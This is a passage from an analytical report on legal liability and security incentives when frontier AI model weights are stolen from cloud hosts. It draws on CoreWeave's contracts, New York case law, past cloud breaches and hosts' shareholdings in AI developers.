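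On the first point, OpenAI could cite section 8, whose list of direct losses includes damages from a disclosure of OpenAI's data caused by a breach of section 6. That item makes sense only if section 6 protects the data. On the second point, OpenAI could say that the security cap still applies when a breach does damage without exposing anything, such as when an intruder sabotages a training run.

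OpenAI has the somewhat better case. CoreWeave included a sentence closing this route in its contract with Meta 17 months earlier, but did not include it in its contract with OpenAI. However, a court would normally consider that history only if it first found the wording ambiguous, and OpenAI could easily lose.

Theft from a provider that met its standards is a more important case for state attackers than for ordinary criminals, because a capable intelligence service could plausibly defeat a host that had passed all its audits. Section 4(b) of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave makes OpenAI solely responsible, despite anything to the contrary elsewhere in the contract. It would apply even if OpenAI argued that CoreWeave had broken section 6 by taking less care of the weights than of its own secrets.

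A stronger promise in the security exhibit could change this result under OpenAI's contract, where the exhibits take precedence over the body. Meta's contract gives precedence to the body.

The developer would generally have to prove both that CoreWeave breached its duties and that the breach let the thief in. If nobody can show how the thief got in, the developer bears the loss under either contract.

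How a court classifies the loss matters a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose CoreWeave breached its standards, the security cap is $500 million, and the theft cost OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI spent $50 million of that on investigating the theft and replacing keys, and the rest was lost revenue.

| How the court treats the theft | CoreWeave pays | OpenAI bears |
|---|---|---|
| A security breach, with lost revenue excluded | $50 million | $9.95 billion |
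| A security breach, with the lost value of the weights counted as a direct loss | $500 million | $9.5 billion |
| A breach of confidentiality or gross negligence | Up to $10 billion | Whatever it can't prove or collect |

In the first row, CoreWeave never reaches its cap, so doubling the cap would change nothing. The blacked-out amounts therefore matter less than they seem to, unless a court decides that the value of the weights is a direct loss. Meta's contract allows the first two results but appears to rule out the third.

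### What a stolen copy is worth

An American appeals court considered a similar loss in *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016). Hackers had copied a customer's list of email addresses from a marketing software company. The customer still had the list but claimed that it was worth less now that others had it too. The court, applying Georgia law, treated the lost value as consequential damages, which the contract excluded. A host could argue that the lost value of stolen weights is also consequential, since it sold computing capacity and the developer still has its model. OpenAI is in a better position than that customer because its contract treats damages from a breach of section 6 as direct, but it would have to show such a breach.

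The developer would also have to quantify its loss. Training costs are a poor measure, because the developer doesn't need to train the model again. It can't use the thief's savings either. In *E.J. Brooks v. Cambridge Security Seals* (2018), New York's highest court ruled that a company whose rival had used its stolen manufacturing secrets could not recover the development costs the rival had avoided, because compensation should measure what the victim lost.

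That leaves lost profits, which New York courts award only if the claimant proves them with reasonable certainty. In *Kenford v. County of Erie* (1986), the same court refused to award twenty years of profits from managing a stadium that was never built, because they were too speculative. An AI developer could also struggle to prove lost profits. An intelligence service may use a stolen model for years without selling access to it, which would endanger the public, but the developer would lose few customers. If the state gave the model to a company that sold a cheap copy, the developer could point to lost sales, but it would have to separate them from sales it lost to better models released around the same time.

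If a developer is publicly listed, the fall in its market value after a theft might provide an estimate of the loss. CBS News reports that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more than $1 trillion, so a 1 percent fall would be about $10 billion. But shareholders would bear that loss, and it would reflect their fears about lawsuits, regulation and future thefts as well as the lost secret.

The developer and the host could avoid most of this argument by agreeing in advance on the sum the host would owe after a theft. New York courts enforce such a term if the actual loss would be hard to calculate and the sum was a reasonable estimate when the parties signed. The legible parts of the two CoreWeave contracts set no sum for stolen data. A host would probably resist a sum in the billions, but even with a modest one, the developer would not have to prove its lost profits.

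### Whether a state's theft is an act of war

Contracts often excuse a party that fails to perform because of an extraordinary event outside its control, known as force majeure. The OpenAI contract lists "act of war" and "government actions or restrictions" among these events. CoreWeave might invoke either if a foreign intelligence service stole a model.

Neither argument looks strong. Under section 13(c), the event must be unforeseeable, impossible to reasonably circumvent, and not due to the party's own negligence. Developers and hosts expect states to try to steal models, and Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about this risk. The party must also give notice within 24 hours of the event's start, a deadline the host would miss if it discovered the theft months later.

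Courts also tend to read the word "war" narrowly. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which the US government attributes to Russia's military, shut down thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023. The last of them settled the following year. The ruling is only a rough guide to a cloud contract, because courts read exclusions in insurance policies especially strictly, but secretly copying a file looks less like war than the NotPetya attack did.

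Meta's clause protects only CoreWeave and doesn't expressly withhold that protection if CoreWeave was negligent. It covers "acts of government", acts of terror and attacks that flood a service with traffic, but it doesn't mention war or data theft. New York courts ordinarily excuse a party only if the clause specifically includes the event. CoreWeave could argue that espionage by a foreign government is an act of government. Meta would reply that the phrase means official measures, such as an order to close a data center.

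Force majeure would matter most if the security exhibit contains an absolute promise, for example that no unauthorized person will ever enter the server room. CoreWeave could break such a promise without being careless, and would then need a legal excuse.

### When a court will set a cap aside

New York law governs both contracts. The state's courts generally hold large companies to the liability caps they agree on, but refuse on public policy grounds to let a party excuse its own gross negligence. *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) defines gross negligence as conduct that shows reckless disregard for others' rights or comes close to intentional wrongdoing. In that case, an alarm company's dispatcher had ignored fire signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, and the state's highest court allowed a gross negligence claim to go to trial.

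A later case is closer to the theft of a model. Burglars broke into the vault of Abacus Federal Savings Bank, and the bank claimed that its security companies had known for weeks or months that the alarm equipment was malfunctioning but had done nothing. In 2012, the court held that these allegations were enough to support a claim of gross negligence. By the same reasoning, a host that ignored repeated warnings about a break-in would face a serious claim of gross negligence, while one that was slow to install a routine update probably would not. The developer would need the host's internal records to find out which had happened.

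In 2020, in a dispute over mortgage securities, the court narrowed the public policy rule, holding that in a contract case it overrides only terms that excuse a party altogether or limit its liability to a nominal sum. This affects Meta more than OpenAI, because OpenAI's contract expressly lifts the cap for gross negligence. Unless a blacked-out passage in Meta's contract does the same, Meta would have to rely on the public policy rule, and a cap of several hundred million dollars would probably stand even if CoreWeave had been grossly negligent.

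OpenAI's exception for willful misconduct may also be narrower than it sounds. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier abandoned a contract that capped damages except for "willful acts". The court read those words as covering truly harmful conduct, not the supplier's deliberate breach for financial reasons. A host that skipped inspections to save money could make the same defense, although the developer could still argue that the decision was reckless.

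A pending case between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike may show how courts treat a liability cap after a large technology failure. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta canceled more than 7,000 flights and put its loss at about $500 million, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). CrowdStrike's lawyers said its liability was limited to a few million dollars at most, less than 2 percent of the claimed loss.

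Delta sued in Georgia, alleging gross negligence among other things. In May 2025, a judge let most of the case proceed, noting Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. The ruling shows that a customer's lawsuit can get past the first stage despite a low liability cap. The judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent or how much it might owe. The case was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

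A developer whose weights were stolen would have a harder case than Delta. In Delta's case, millions of computers crashed at once and investigators soon traced the failure to one file from one company, whereas an intelligence service stealing weights tries to leave no such trace. Delta also has receipts for hotel rooms and refunds, while most of a developer's loss would be revenue it might have earned.

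CrowdStrike's shareholders and the airline passengers have had less success than Delta. A federal judge in Texas dismissed both groups' lawsuits, though the passengers appealed and the shareholders could amend their complaint. The shareholders had cited former employees who said the company had no test plans and no quality assurance team. Securities law requires a strong sign of intent to defraud, and the judge found none, but a customer can prove gross negligence without showing that intent.

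CrowdStrike's shares fell 32 percent in the 11 days after the outage, which erased $25 billion of its market value. That loss was about fifty times what Delta claims. But CrowdStrike's failure was impossible to hide, and its share price later recovered.

### Whether the provider could pay

Even with a right to unlimited damages, a developer can collect only what the host can pay. CoreWeave reported revenue of $1.9 billion and a net loss of $863 million for 2024. It has since grown quickly, largely by borrowing against its chips and customer contracts. If a judgment pushed it into bankruptcy, the lenders would have first claim on those assets, and the developer, normally an unsecured creditor, would get a share of what was left.

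The developer's contract might also end up with a subsidiary of the host. CoreWeave may transfer its contract with OpenAI to an affiliate without OpenAI's consent. It needs Meta's consent to transfer their contract, but the contract treats a refusal as unreasonable if the affiliate has passed Meta's checks and will use the contract to finance an order. A parent company normally remains responsible after such a transfer unless the customer releases it, so a developer should not sign any document that releases the parent.

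Insurance would cover only part of a very large loss, because cyber policies for a single company have limits far below $10 billion. In 2023, the Lloyd's of London market also began requiring its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. A quiet theft of weights might still be covered, but an individual policy can exclude more than Lloyd's requires.

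Both contracts forbid the customer, OpenAI or Meta, to withhold fees to cover what CoreWeave owes it. Customers often deduct such debts from their next bill, which would protect a developer if its host couldn't pay. After a theft, the developer would have to keep paying CoreWeave while it sued. It could end the contract over a serious breach only if CoreWeave failed to fix the problem within a set period. CoreWeave might be able to repair the weakness in that time, even though nobody could recover the weights.

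For the largest developers, keeping most of the risk may be more realistic than trying to collect from a small host. thezvi calculates that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, though it has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Anthropic could absorb a $10 billion loss that would ruin Nscale or Lambda. But a host that can't pay for a theft has less financial reason to prevent one, so a developer renting from such a host should use its bargaining power to get inspections and stricter security rather than a higher liability cap.

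## Who could have prevented or noticed past cloud breaches

Under CoreWeave's contracts, who pays after a theft depends largely on how the thief got in. A court deciding a negligence claim or applying a safe harbor also has to know whose safeguard failed. Three earlier breaches show how hard that can be to determine. In 2019 a criminal copied the bank Capital One's records from Amazon's cloud. In 2023 Chinese hackers read email that Microsoft hosted. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyzes other companies' data.

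### Microsoft's hosted email, 2023

Microsoft operates the email service Exchange Online and holds the mail on its own servers, much as AWS operates Bedrock and holds the models. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and about 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, published the fullest account, *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). It links the group to the Chinese government and reports that the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

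The hackers had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's login system uses to mark users' digital passes as genuine. With it, they could forge passes that Microsoft's servers accepted. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it still replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. Microsoft had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still valid. A separate software mistake let a consumer key open business and government mailboxes too.

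Microsoft controlled all of these safeguards. The State Department could not have replaced the key or corrected the software, however well it protected its own passwords. The Board compared Microsoft with its competitors and concluded, partly on that basis, that the intrusion was preventable. Google, for instance, kept a record of many of the passes it issued so that it could recognize a forgery. Each of the technical safeguards that the Board recommended was already in use by at least one large provider. A court would want the same comparison in a negligence case, though the Board learned about the competitors' practices largely from the competitors themselves.

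Microsoft didn't notice the forged passes, but the State Department did, on June 15. The department had a log of who opened mail in each mailbox, which Microsoft then sold only with a premium license. Its analysts had used the log to build an alarm for unusual access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alarm had been wrong before, and this activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Few if any other victims had bought the log. The Board also heard that few organizations analyzed the log in detail, so buying it would not have been enough.

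Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had used stolen credentials or compromised devices, which would have put the failure on the customer's side. It took Microsoft ten days to discover that the hackers were using Microsoft's own key. Meanwhile, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent two days collecting victims' devices. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken its data on June 21, but logs later showed that they had had access since June 6. Commerce hadn't bought the premium log, so it couldn't check for itself. An AI developer that relies on its host to explain a theft could be misled in the same way, even if the host is honest.

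When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, and it lacked the logs that might have shown how. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and an attack using a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It soon realized that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, and it told the Board so in November. It didn't correct the public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

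We can still divide blame fairly between Microsoft and its customers despite this gap. However the hackers got the key, Microsoft was responsible for leaving an old key valid and for letting it open the wrong accounts. But a contract or safe harbor based on existing audits might have excused Microsoft. Its government cloud had FedRAMP approval, and the Board found that the government's compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices.

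In written testimony to a House committee, Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised, without "equivocation or hesitation", and apologized (Smith, 2024, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*). He also said that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security.

The Board had no power to fine Microsoft or make it compensate anyone, but Microsoft did give up some revenue from logs. CISA (2023) announced in July that many customers would get more logs for free. In early 2024, according to CISA, Microsoft extended this to all federal civilian agencies and raised the default storage period from 90 to 180 days.

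The Board recommended that every cloud provider go further by giving customers free logs of all access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, and keeping those logs for at least six months. On Bedrock, a developer could use such a log to see who had accessed the account that holds its weights, provided the rule counted the developer as a customer.

### Capital One's records on Amazon's cloud, 2019

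Capital One rented infrastructure from Amazon and configured its own security on it, as a developer does on rented virtual servers. In March 2019, a former Amazon employee used a mistake in the bank's firewall settings to copy the personal data of about 98 million Americans. The bank's regulator, the OCC, fined it $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving to the cloud and for not fixing the shortcomings in time (OCC, 2020). Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) reports that the regulator also found fault with the bank's network controls and its protection against data loss. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings, according to ORX News.

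The fine went to the US Treasury, which resembles Holmström's idea of paying an outsider, except that only one member of the team paid.

Neither company detected the theft when it happened. It took place on March 22 and 23, and the bank apparently discovered it on July 17, according to the Consumer Law Group's *Re-Amended Application for Authorization*, filed in a Canadian lawsuit against both companies. The FBI's criminal complaint says a stranger emailed the bank that day about leaked data on a public website.

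Amazon said its cloud had "functioned as designed" and that the Capital One thief had come in through a misconfigured application, not the underlying infrastructure. The D&O Diary's *Is Amazon Liable for the Capital One Hack* (2019) asked how Amazon could be so sure so soon. Capital One didn't blame Amazon, and both companies stressed that the weakness was not specific to the cloud. Fortune (2019) reported that some experts disagreed. One of them, Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, pointed to Amazon's technical setup.

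Amazon and its critics could both be right, because a system can work as designed while the design makes a customer's mistake more damaging. Prosecutors said the thief searched Amazon's cloud for misconfigured accounts and took data from more than 30 organizations. Each customer would have had to find its own mistake, but Amazon could make such mistakes less dangerous for all customers. In November 2019, Amazon released a stricter version of the feature that gives programs their temporary credentials, but customers had to opt in. Capital One controlled the safeguard that failed, yet by Calabresi's principle Amazon should arguably have borne part of the loss.

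No court decided whether it should. Capital One's customers filed more than 60 lawsuits, which a federal court in Virginia handled together. In September 2020 the judge let most of the claims proceed, including claims against Amazon (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack*, 2020). The customers argued that Amazon should have known about the threats to Capital One's data and made sure its networks were secure (MLex, *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case*, 2021).

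The two companies handed over nearly 3 million pages of documents, and the customers' lawyers questioned witnesses in 48 depositions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). Both companies had asked the judge to rule in their favor without a trial, but the parties settled in December 2021 before he decided.

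Capital One agreed to pay $190 million to settle the customers' lawsuit, and both it and Amazon denied all liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Capital One Agrees to $190 Million Settlement in Cyber Lawsuit* (2021). The customers' lawyers received $53.2 million of this, according to Jarvis's *Court OKs $53.2M In Atty Fees In Capital One Data Breach Suit* (2022). The bank had reported spending more than $100 million on its response to the breach. With the fine, its costs came to more than $370 million before any insurance. The settlement required Capital One to pay, though Amazon may have contributed under a private arrangement.

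Capital One had good reason not to quarrel with Amazon, because it was closing its own data centers. It had eight in 2014 and planned to have none by the end of 2020. A developer with a ten-year commitment to its host may be just as reluctant to accuse that host in public, and outsiders would then learn even less about who was at fault for a theft.

### Snowflake's customers, 2024

Between about April and June 2024, thieves allegedly took the personal information of more than 500 million people from the accounts of Snowflake customers such as AT&T, Ticketmaster and Advance Auto Parts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. Bloomberg Government's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) puts the number of affected organizations at 165 or more.

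The security company Mandiant found that the thieves had logged in with stolen usernames and passwords, many taken from infected computers outside Snowflake. The accounts did not have multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone (American Banker's *Credit unions win round against Snowflake in data breach case*). Mandiant appears to have spotted the campaign before Snowflake. In April 2024 it examined stolen records that turned out to come from one customer's account, and in May it warned Snowflake that other customers were affected.

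Snowflake said it had found no sign that a flaw in its platform or a break-in at the company had caused the thefts. Its division of duties made customers responsible for their users' logins. Customers could have required a second proof of identity through their own login systems, replaced old passwords, or allowed logins only from known networks.

But Snowflake had made multifactor login optional, and a customer's administrator had no simple way to require every user to enroll. Snowflake gave administrators that option in July 2024, soon after the thefts, and made multifactor login the default for new accounts that October. The speed of the change suggests that Snowflake could have made it earlier without much difficulty, though some customers might have disliked the inconvenience.

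The courts haven't yet decided who was at fault. In October 2025, Judge Brian Morris in Montana dismissed one of four claims by card-issuing credit unions and let the other three proceed against both Snowflake and Ticketmaster. American Banker reports that he found it plausible that both companies had a duty to protect customers' data with additional security. A customer's control over its passwords therefore did not automatically relieve the host of responsibility. The credit unions have got further than the banks in the Schnucks case, whose negligence claims failed under the economic loss rule.

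The same month, the judge let consumers pursue claims under the laws of California, Montana and Massachusetts (MLex, *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward*, 2025). He also refused to force their claims into private arbitration (Grande, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, 2025). Arbitration would have kept much of the evidence out of public view.

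Some claims have ended without a ruling on fault. The U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) permanently ended one group's case against Snowflake in December, at both sides' request. Such dismissals usually follow a settlement, but the order doesn't establish that Snowflake paid anything. AT&T agreed in 2025 to pay $28 million over the data taken from its Snowflake account, as part of a larger settlement. The U.S. Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order*, apparently from July 2026, added another lawsuit involving AT&T to the litigation in Montana.

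### Control, prevention and detection

| | Microsoft, 2023 | Capital One, 2019 | Snowflake, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the failed safeguard | Host | Customer | Customers |
| Who else could have reduced the risk | Probably nobody | Amazon, with a safer design | Snowflake, by requiring multifactor login |
| Who noticed first | A customer | A stranger | An outside security company |
| Who is known to have paid | Nobody, beyond each party's own costs | Capital One, more than $370 million | AT&T, $28 million; other claims continue |

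The shared responsibility model assigns each task to whoever controls it, so the customer would bear all the blame in two of these cases. If blame depended instead on the cheapest way to prevent the loss, it would also matter why the host made a protection optional or let a common mistake do so much damage. This matters to an AI developer that rents virtual servers, because the developer controls the accounts but the host designs the tools for protecting them. A contract that divides losses by fault would need to specify whether the design of those tools can count as fault.

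The host was not the first to notice the breach in any of the three cases. That supports giving customers good logs and paying someone other than the host to watch for thefts. But hosts may detect and stop many attacks that never become public, so three famous failures can't show how often hosts miss an attack, or how often the host rather than the customer is at fault.

The cases are also imperfect guides to the theft of a model. Two of the attackers were criminals, not intelligence services, none of the attackers took model weights, and none of the breaches involved bare metal servers. A developer might notice a transfer of several terabytes more easily than the State Department noticed someone reading email, but by then the thief might already have a full copy.

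There may also be similar state operations that nobody has discovered. One customer discovered the Storm-0558 intrusion because it had paid for an extra log and built its own alarm. If the hackers had chosen only victims without that log, they might have kept reading the mail unnoticed.

### Public catalogs of cloud flaws

To judge the next breach, outsiders would need to know which flaws the host had and when it learned of them. The software mistake that helped Storm-0558 was of a kind that providers can fix without their customers' help and often don't disclose. The Board recommended that providers list all such flaws in the main public catalog, which gives each one a CVE identifier.

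The records that do exist are under strain. The Atlantic Council reports that the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which adds technical details to CVE entries, listed 339,010 flaws in March 2026. Submissions grew by 32 percent in 2024, and the agency that runs the database admitted in early 2025 that its backlog was still growing. CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers have actually used had 1,551 entries, but CISA has lost staff, which probably makes the catalog harder to maintain.

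Nobody checks systematically whether a flaw found in one cloud also exists in others. Different companies' clouds can share a flaw because they use the same open-source software or a similar design. This is a particular problem for a developer with six hosts, since one host may fix a flaw that another doesn't know it has. The security company Wiz supports a public database of cloud flaws, but the database's maintainers can't force providers to contribute. Google paid outside researchers about $3.6 million in a year for reporting flaws in its cloud, but it decides which reports qualify and doesn't have to publish what it learns.

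A host may also say little after an incident. In 2025, Oracle denied a breach of its main cloud, then told customers that a hacker had taken usernames from two obsolete servers that it said were not part of that cloud. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's communications as an example of how companies can avoid being open with customers when no law requires it.

### Investigations and mandatory reports

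The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel companies to give evidence, but Microsoft cooperated fully and answered questions that its customers had no power to ask. The mistaken explanation of the stolen key might have stood for longer if the Board had not persisted. The administration dissolved the Board in early 2025, and developers and members of the public who doubt a host's explanation of a breach have had no equivalent body to turn to since. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, but the Capital One litigation lasted years and ended without a finding.

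With mandatory reporting, the government would at least learn that something had happened. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires covered companies to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably concluding that it has occurred. The duty begins only once a final rule takes effect, and the government had delayed that rule until May 2026, according to the Atlantic Council.

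Even with the rule in force, the Act would do little to settle who was at fault, because it exempts the reports from public records requests and bars parties from using them as evidence in court. This protection encourages companies to report candidly, but a developer suing its host would have to obtain the same facts some other way.

A securities rule adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The theft of a leading model would probably be material to Anthropic once its shares trade publicly. But Amazon or Microsoft could decide that the theft of one customer's model was not material to its much larger business, and then the rule would not require it to disclose the theft.

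### Leaks and thefts of AI companies' assets

RAND counted two model leaks, of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases the weights got out through people who had legitimate access, not through a break-in at a cloud provider, so the leaks don't show how well cloud hosts protect weights. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers before someone posted it online, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

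In November 2025, OpenAI announced that an attacker had taken data from Mixpanel, a company it used to analyze activity on its website. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations of some business users, but no conversations, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. The incident shows that attackers can get a developer's data through its suppliers, though Mixpanel did not hold any model weights.

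A lack of publicly known thefts of frontier weights from cloud hosts would be weak evidence that none had happened, because a host might not notice a theft, or might notice it and have no duty to announce it.

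## Whether owning part of the developer makes the provider more careful

A host that owns shares in the developer loses money when a theft lowers the developer's value, even if nobody can prove how the thief got in. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own part of a developer whose models they host. If owning those shares makes them more careful, the limits on liability in their contracts and the difficulty of proving fault matter less.

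### Who owns what in late 2026

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Amazon would then own 14.7 percent of the company and Google 13.7 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two stakes at more than $300 billion at that price.

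Besides its shares in Anthropic, Amazon has convertible notes at risk. These are loans it can exchange for more shares, and exchanging all of them would raise its stake to 23.8 percent. An ownership cap prevents this for now, and Amazon chose not to waive it, but the notes still gain or lose value with the share price.

Both companies hold non-voting shares, a class that Anthropic says is held mainly by strategic business partners. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and no right to send an observer. Amazon can protect its investment by taking more care in its own data centers, but its shares don't let it demand better security at Anthropic.

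Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and Nvidia committed $10 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports. Both also bought shares in a private sale at the time of the stock market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Seven companies divided the $26 billion sale, which amounted to about 2.4 percent of Anthropic at the offering price.

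Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. Its share has since shrunk because OpenAI has issued new shares to other investors. Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* reports that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, and that Microsoft did not take part. On those figures, Microsoft's stake would have fallen to about 23 percent. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, covers a later round that would barely change that percentage. At the reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 23 percent stake would be worth nearly $290 billion.

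| Company | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | What the developers have committed to spend on its cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7%, or 23.8% with all notes converted | Invested in February 2026 | Anthropic $110 billion, OpenAI about $138 billion |
| Google | 13.7% | None known | Anthropic $121.3 billion; OpenAI is also a customer |
| Microsoft | Committed $5 billion, later bought more | About 23% (estimate) | OpenAI $250 billion, Anthropic $44.9 billion |
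| Nvidia | Committed $10 billion, later bought more | Invested in February 2026 | Mainly sells chips to the hosts |

When Amazon invested in OpenAI, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its earlier $38 billion agreement with AWS. Some of the investors' money depends on how the developer's business grows. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in installments of $5 billion, each requiring Anthropic to reach a target for computing capacity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make much of its funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out. These conditions reward Anthropic for expanding quickly. An investor could also require the developer and the host to pass a test break-in before it makes a payment, but no such condition is public.

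### What a shareholding adds to the example

Suppose the provider in the earlier example, whose liability is capped at 100, also owns 27 percent of the developer. (The amounts are still invented and in millions of dollars.) If a theft destroys 10,000 of the developer's value, the provider pays 100 under the contract, which leaves the developer with a loss of 9,900. As a shareholder, the provider bears 27 percent of that, or 2,673. Its total loss is 2,773, compared with 100 if it owned no shares.

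The provider stops increasing its spending when (1+y)² = 0.04 × 2,773, so its spending rises from 1 to 9.5. The total cost falls from 240 to 86.5. The table shows the same calculation for other stakes.

| Provider's stake in the developer | Provider spends | Yearly chance of theft | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.2% | 240.0 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 1.0% | 124.9 |
| 14.7% (Amazon's shares in Anthropic) | 6.9 | 0.7% | 96.6 |
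| 23.8% (Amazon's shares and notes) | 8.9 | 0.6% | 88.3 |
| 27% (Microsoft's stake in OpenAI in October 2025) | 9.5 | 0.6% | 86.5 |
| 100% (one company owns both) | 19.0 | 0.4% | 78.0 |

The first few percent do most of the good, because a host with almost nothing at stake has left the cheapest precautions undone.

The developer has as much reason to be careful as before, because its other shareholders bear 73 percent of its loss and pay 73 percent of its security costs. The provider pays for all of its own precautions but bears only about 28 percent of the loss, so it still spends only half the efficient amount.

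Ownership also helps when a thief needs to defeat only the weaker of two defenses. In this weakest-link version of the example, the cap alone led to a total cost of 286. If the provider also owns 27 percent of the developer, each company spends 13.9 and the total cost falls to 81.5, close to the efficient level of 78.

All of this assumes that whoever sets the host's security budget thinks like a shareholder. If a theft cost Anthropic $10 billion, Amazon would lose about $1.5 billion on its stake, or 0.05 percent of Amazon's $2.79 trillion market value. On Anthropic's first day of trading, that stake gained about $55 billion as Anthropic's share price rose from $83 to $111.50. A manager deciding whether to pay for another round of hardware inspections is unlikely to notice a $1.5 billion loss amid swings of that size, unless Amazon's leadership makes it part of the manager's job.

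Amazon may have more to lose as a supplier than as a shareholder. Mint reports that Anthropic can cancel its $110 billion commitment only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. It isn't public whether poor security would count as a material breach. If a theft through Amazon's systems let Anthropic out of a tenth of the commitment, Amazon would lose $11 billion in sales, though it could rent some of the capacity to others.

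The hosts also earn fees when they resell Claude. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) cites an estimate that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude they sold in 2025. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. At that share of sales and the 2025 fee rate, a theft that cost Anthropic $10 billion in sales would cost the three hosts together about $770 million in fees.

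### A theft that never reaches the share price

If an intelligence service steals a model and keeps the theft secret, the developer may lose few customers, and investors have no news to react to. Owning part of the developer then gives the host little reason to prevent the kind of theft that most worries governments.

A theft can eventually hurt shareholders, as it did at the American company AMSC. Its largest customer, the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel, stole its control software with the help of an AMSC employee. AMSC's shares collapsed in April 2011, when Sinovel stopped accepting deliveries, but AMSC didn't discover the stolen software until June. The US Justice Department put the loss to shareholders at more than $1 billion. The shares fell because a customer was using the stolen software instead of paying for it. A spy agency that uses a stolen model only for its own operations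 might never affect the developer's share price.

Research on how breaches affect share prices mostly covers breaches that companies have announced. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of the announcement. Such a study can't measure the effect of thefts that nobody announces.

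To see roughly how much secrecy matters in the worked example, suppose that only one theft in ten costs the developer anything or leads to a claim, while the other nine do the same damage to the public. The provider with a 27 percent stake then spends 2.3 instead of 9.5, and the developer spends only 5.3. The total cost to society is about 191. Without the stake, the provider would spend nothing and the total would be about 469. The stake still helps a good deal, but both companies spend far less than the efficient 19.

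A shareholding can also discourage a host from looking for a theft or announcing one. If news of a theft would take $10 billion off the developer's value, a host with a 27 percent stake would lose $2.7 billion by revealing it, on top of any damages. Securities law limits what the host can hide from investors and forbids it to sell its shares based on secret information. But a host that never investigates a suspicious transfer has no findings to disclose, which is another reason to have someone else watch for thefts.

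### An owner that also competes

Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic describing the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Google sells Gemini, Amazon has its own models, and Microsoft introduced seven of its own in 2026. If a theft damages a developer, some of its customers may move to the host's own models.

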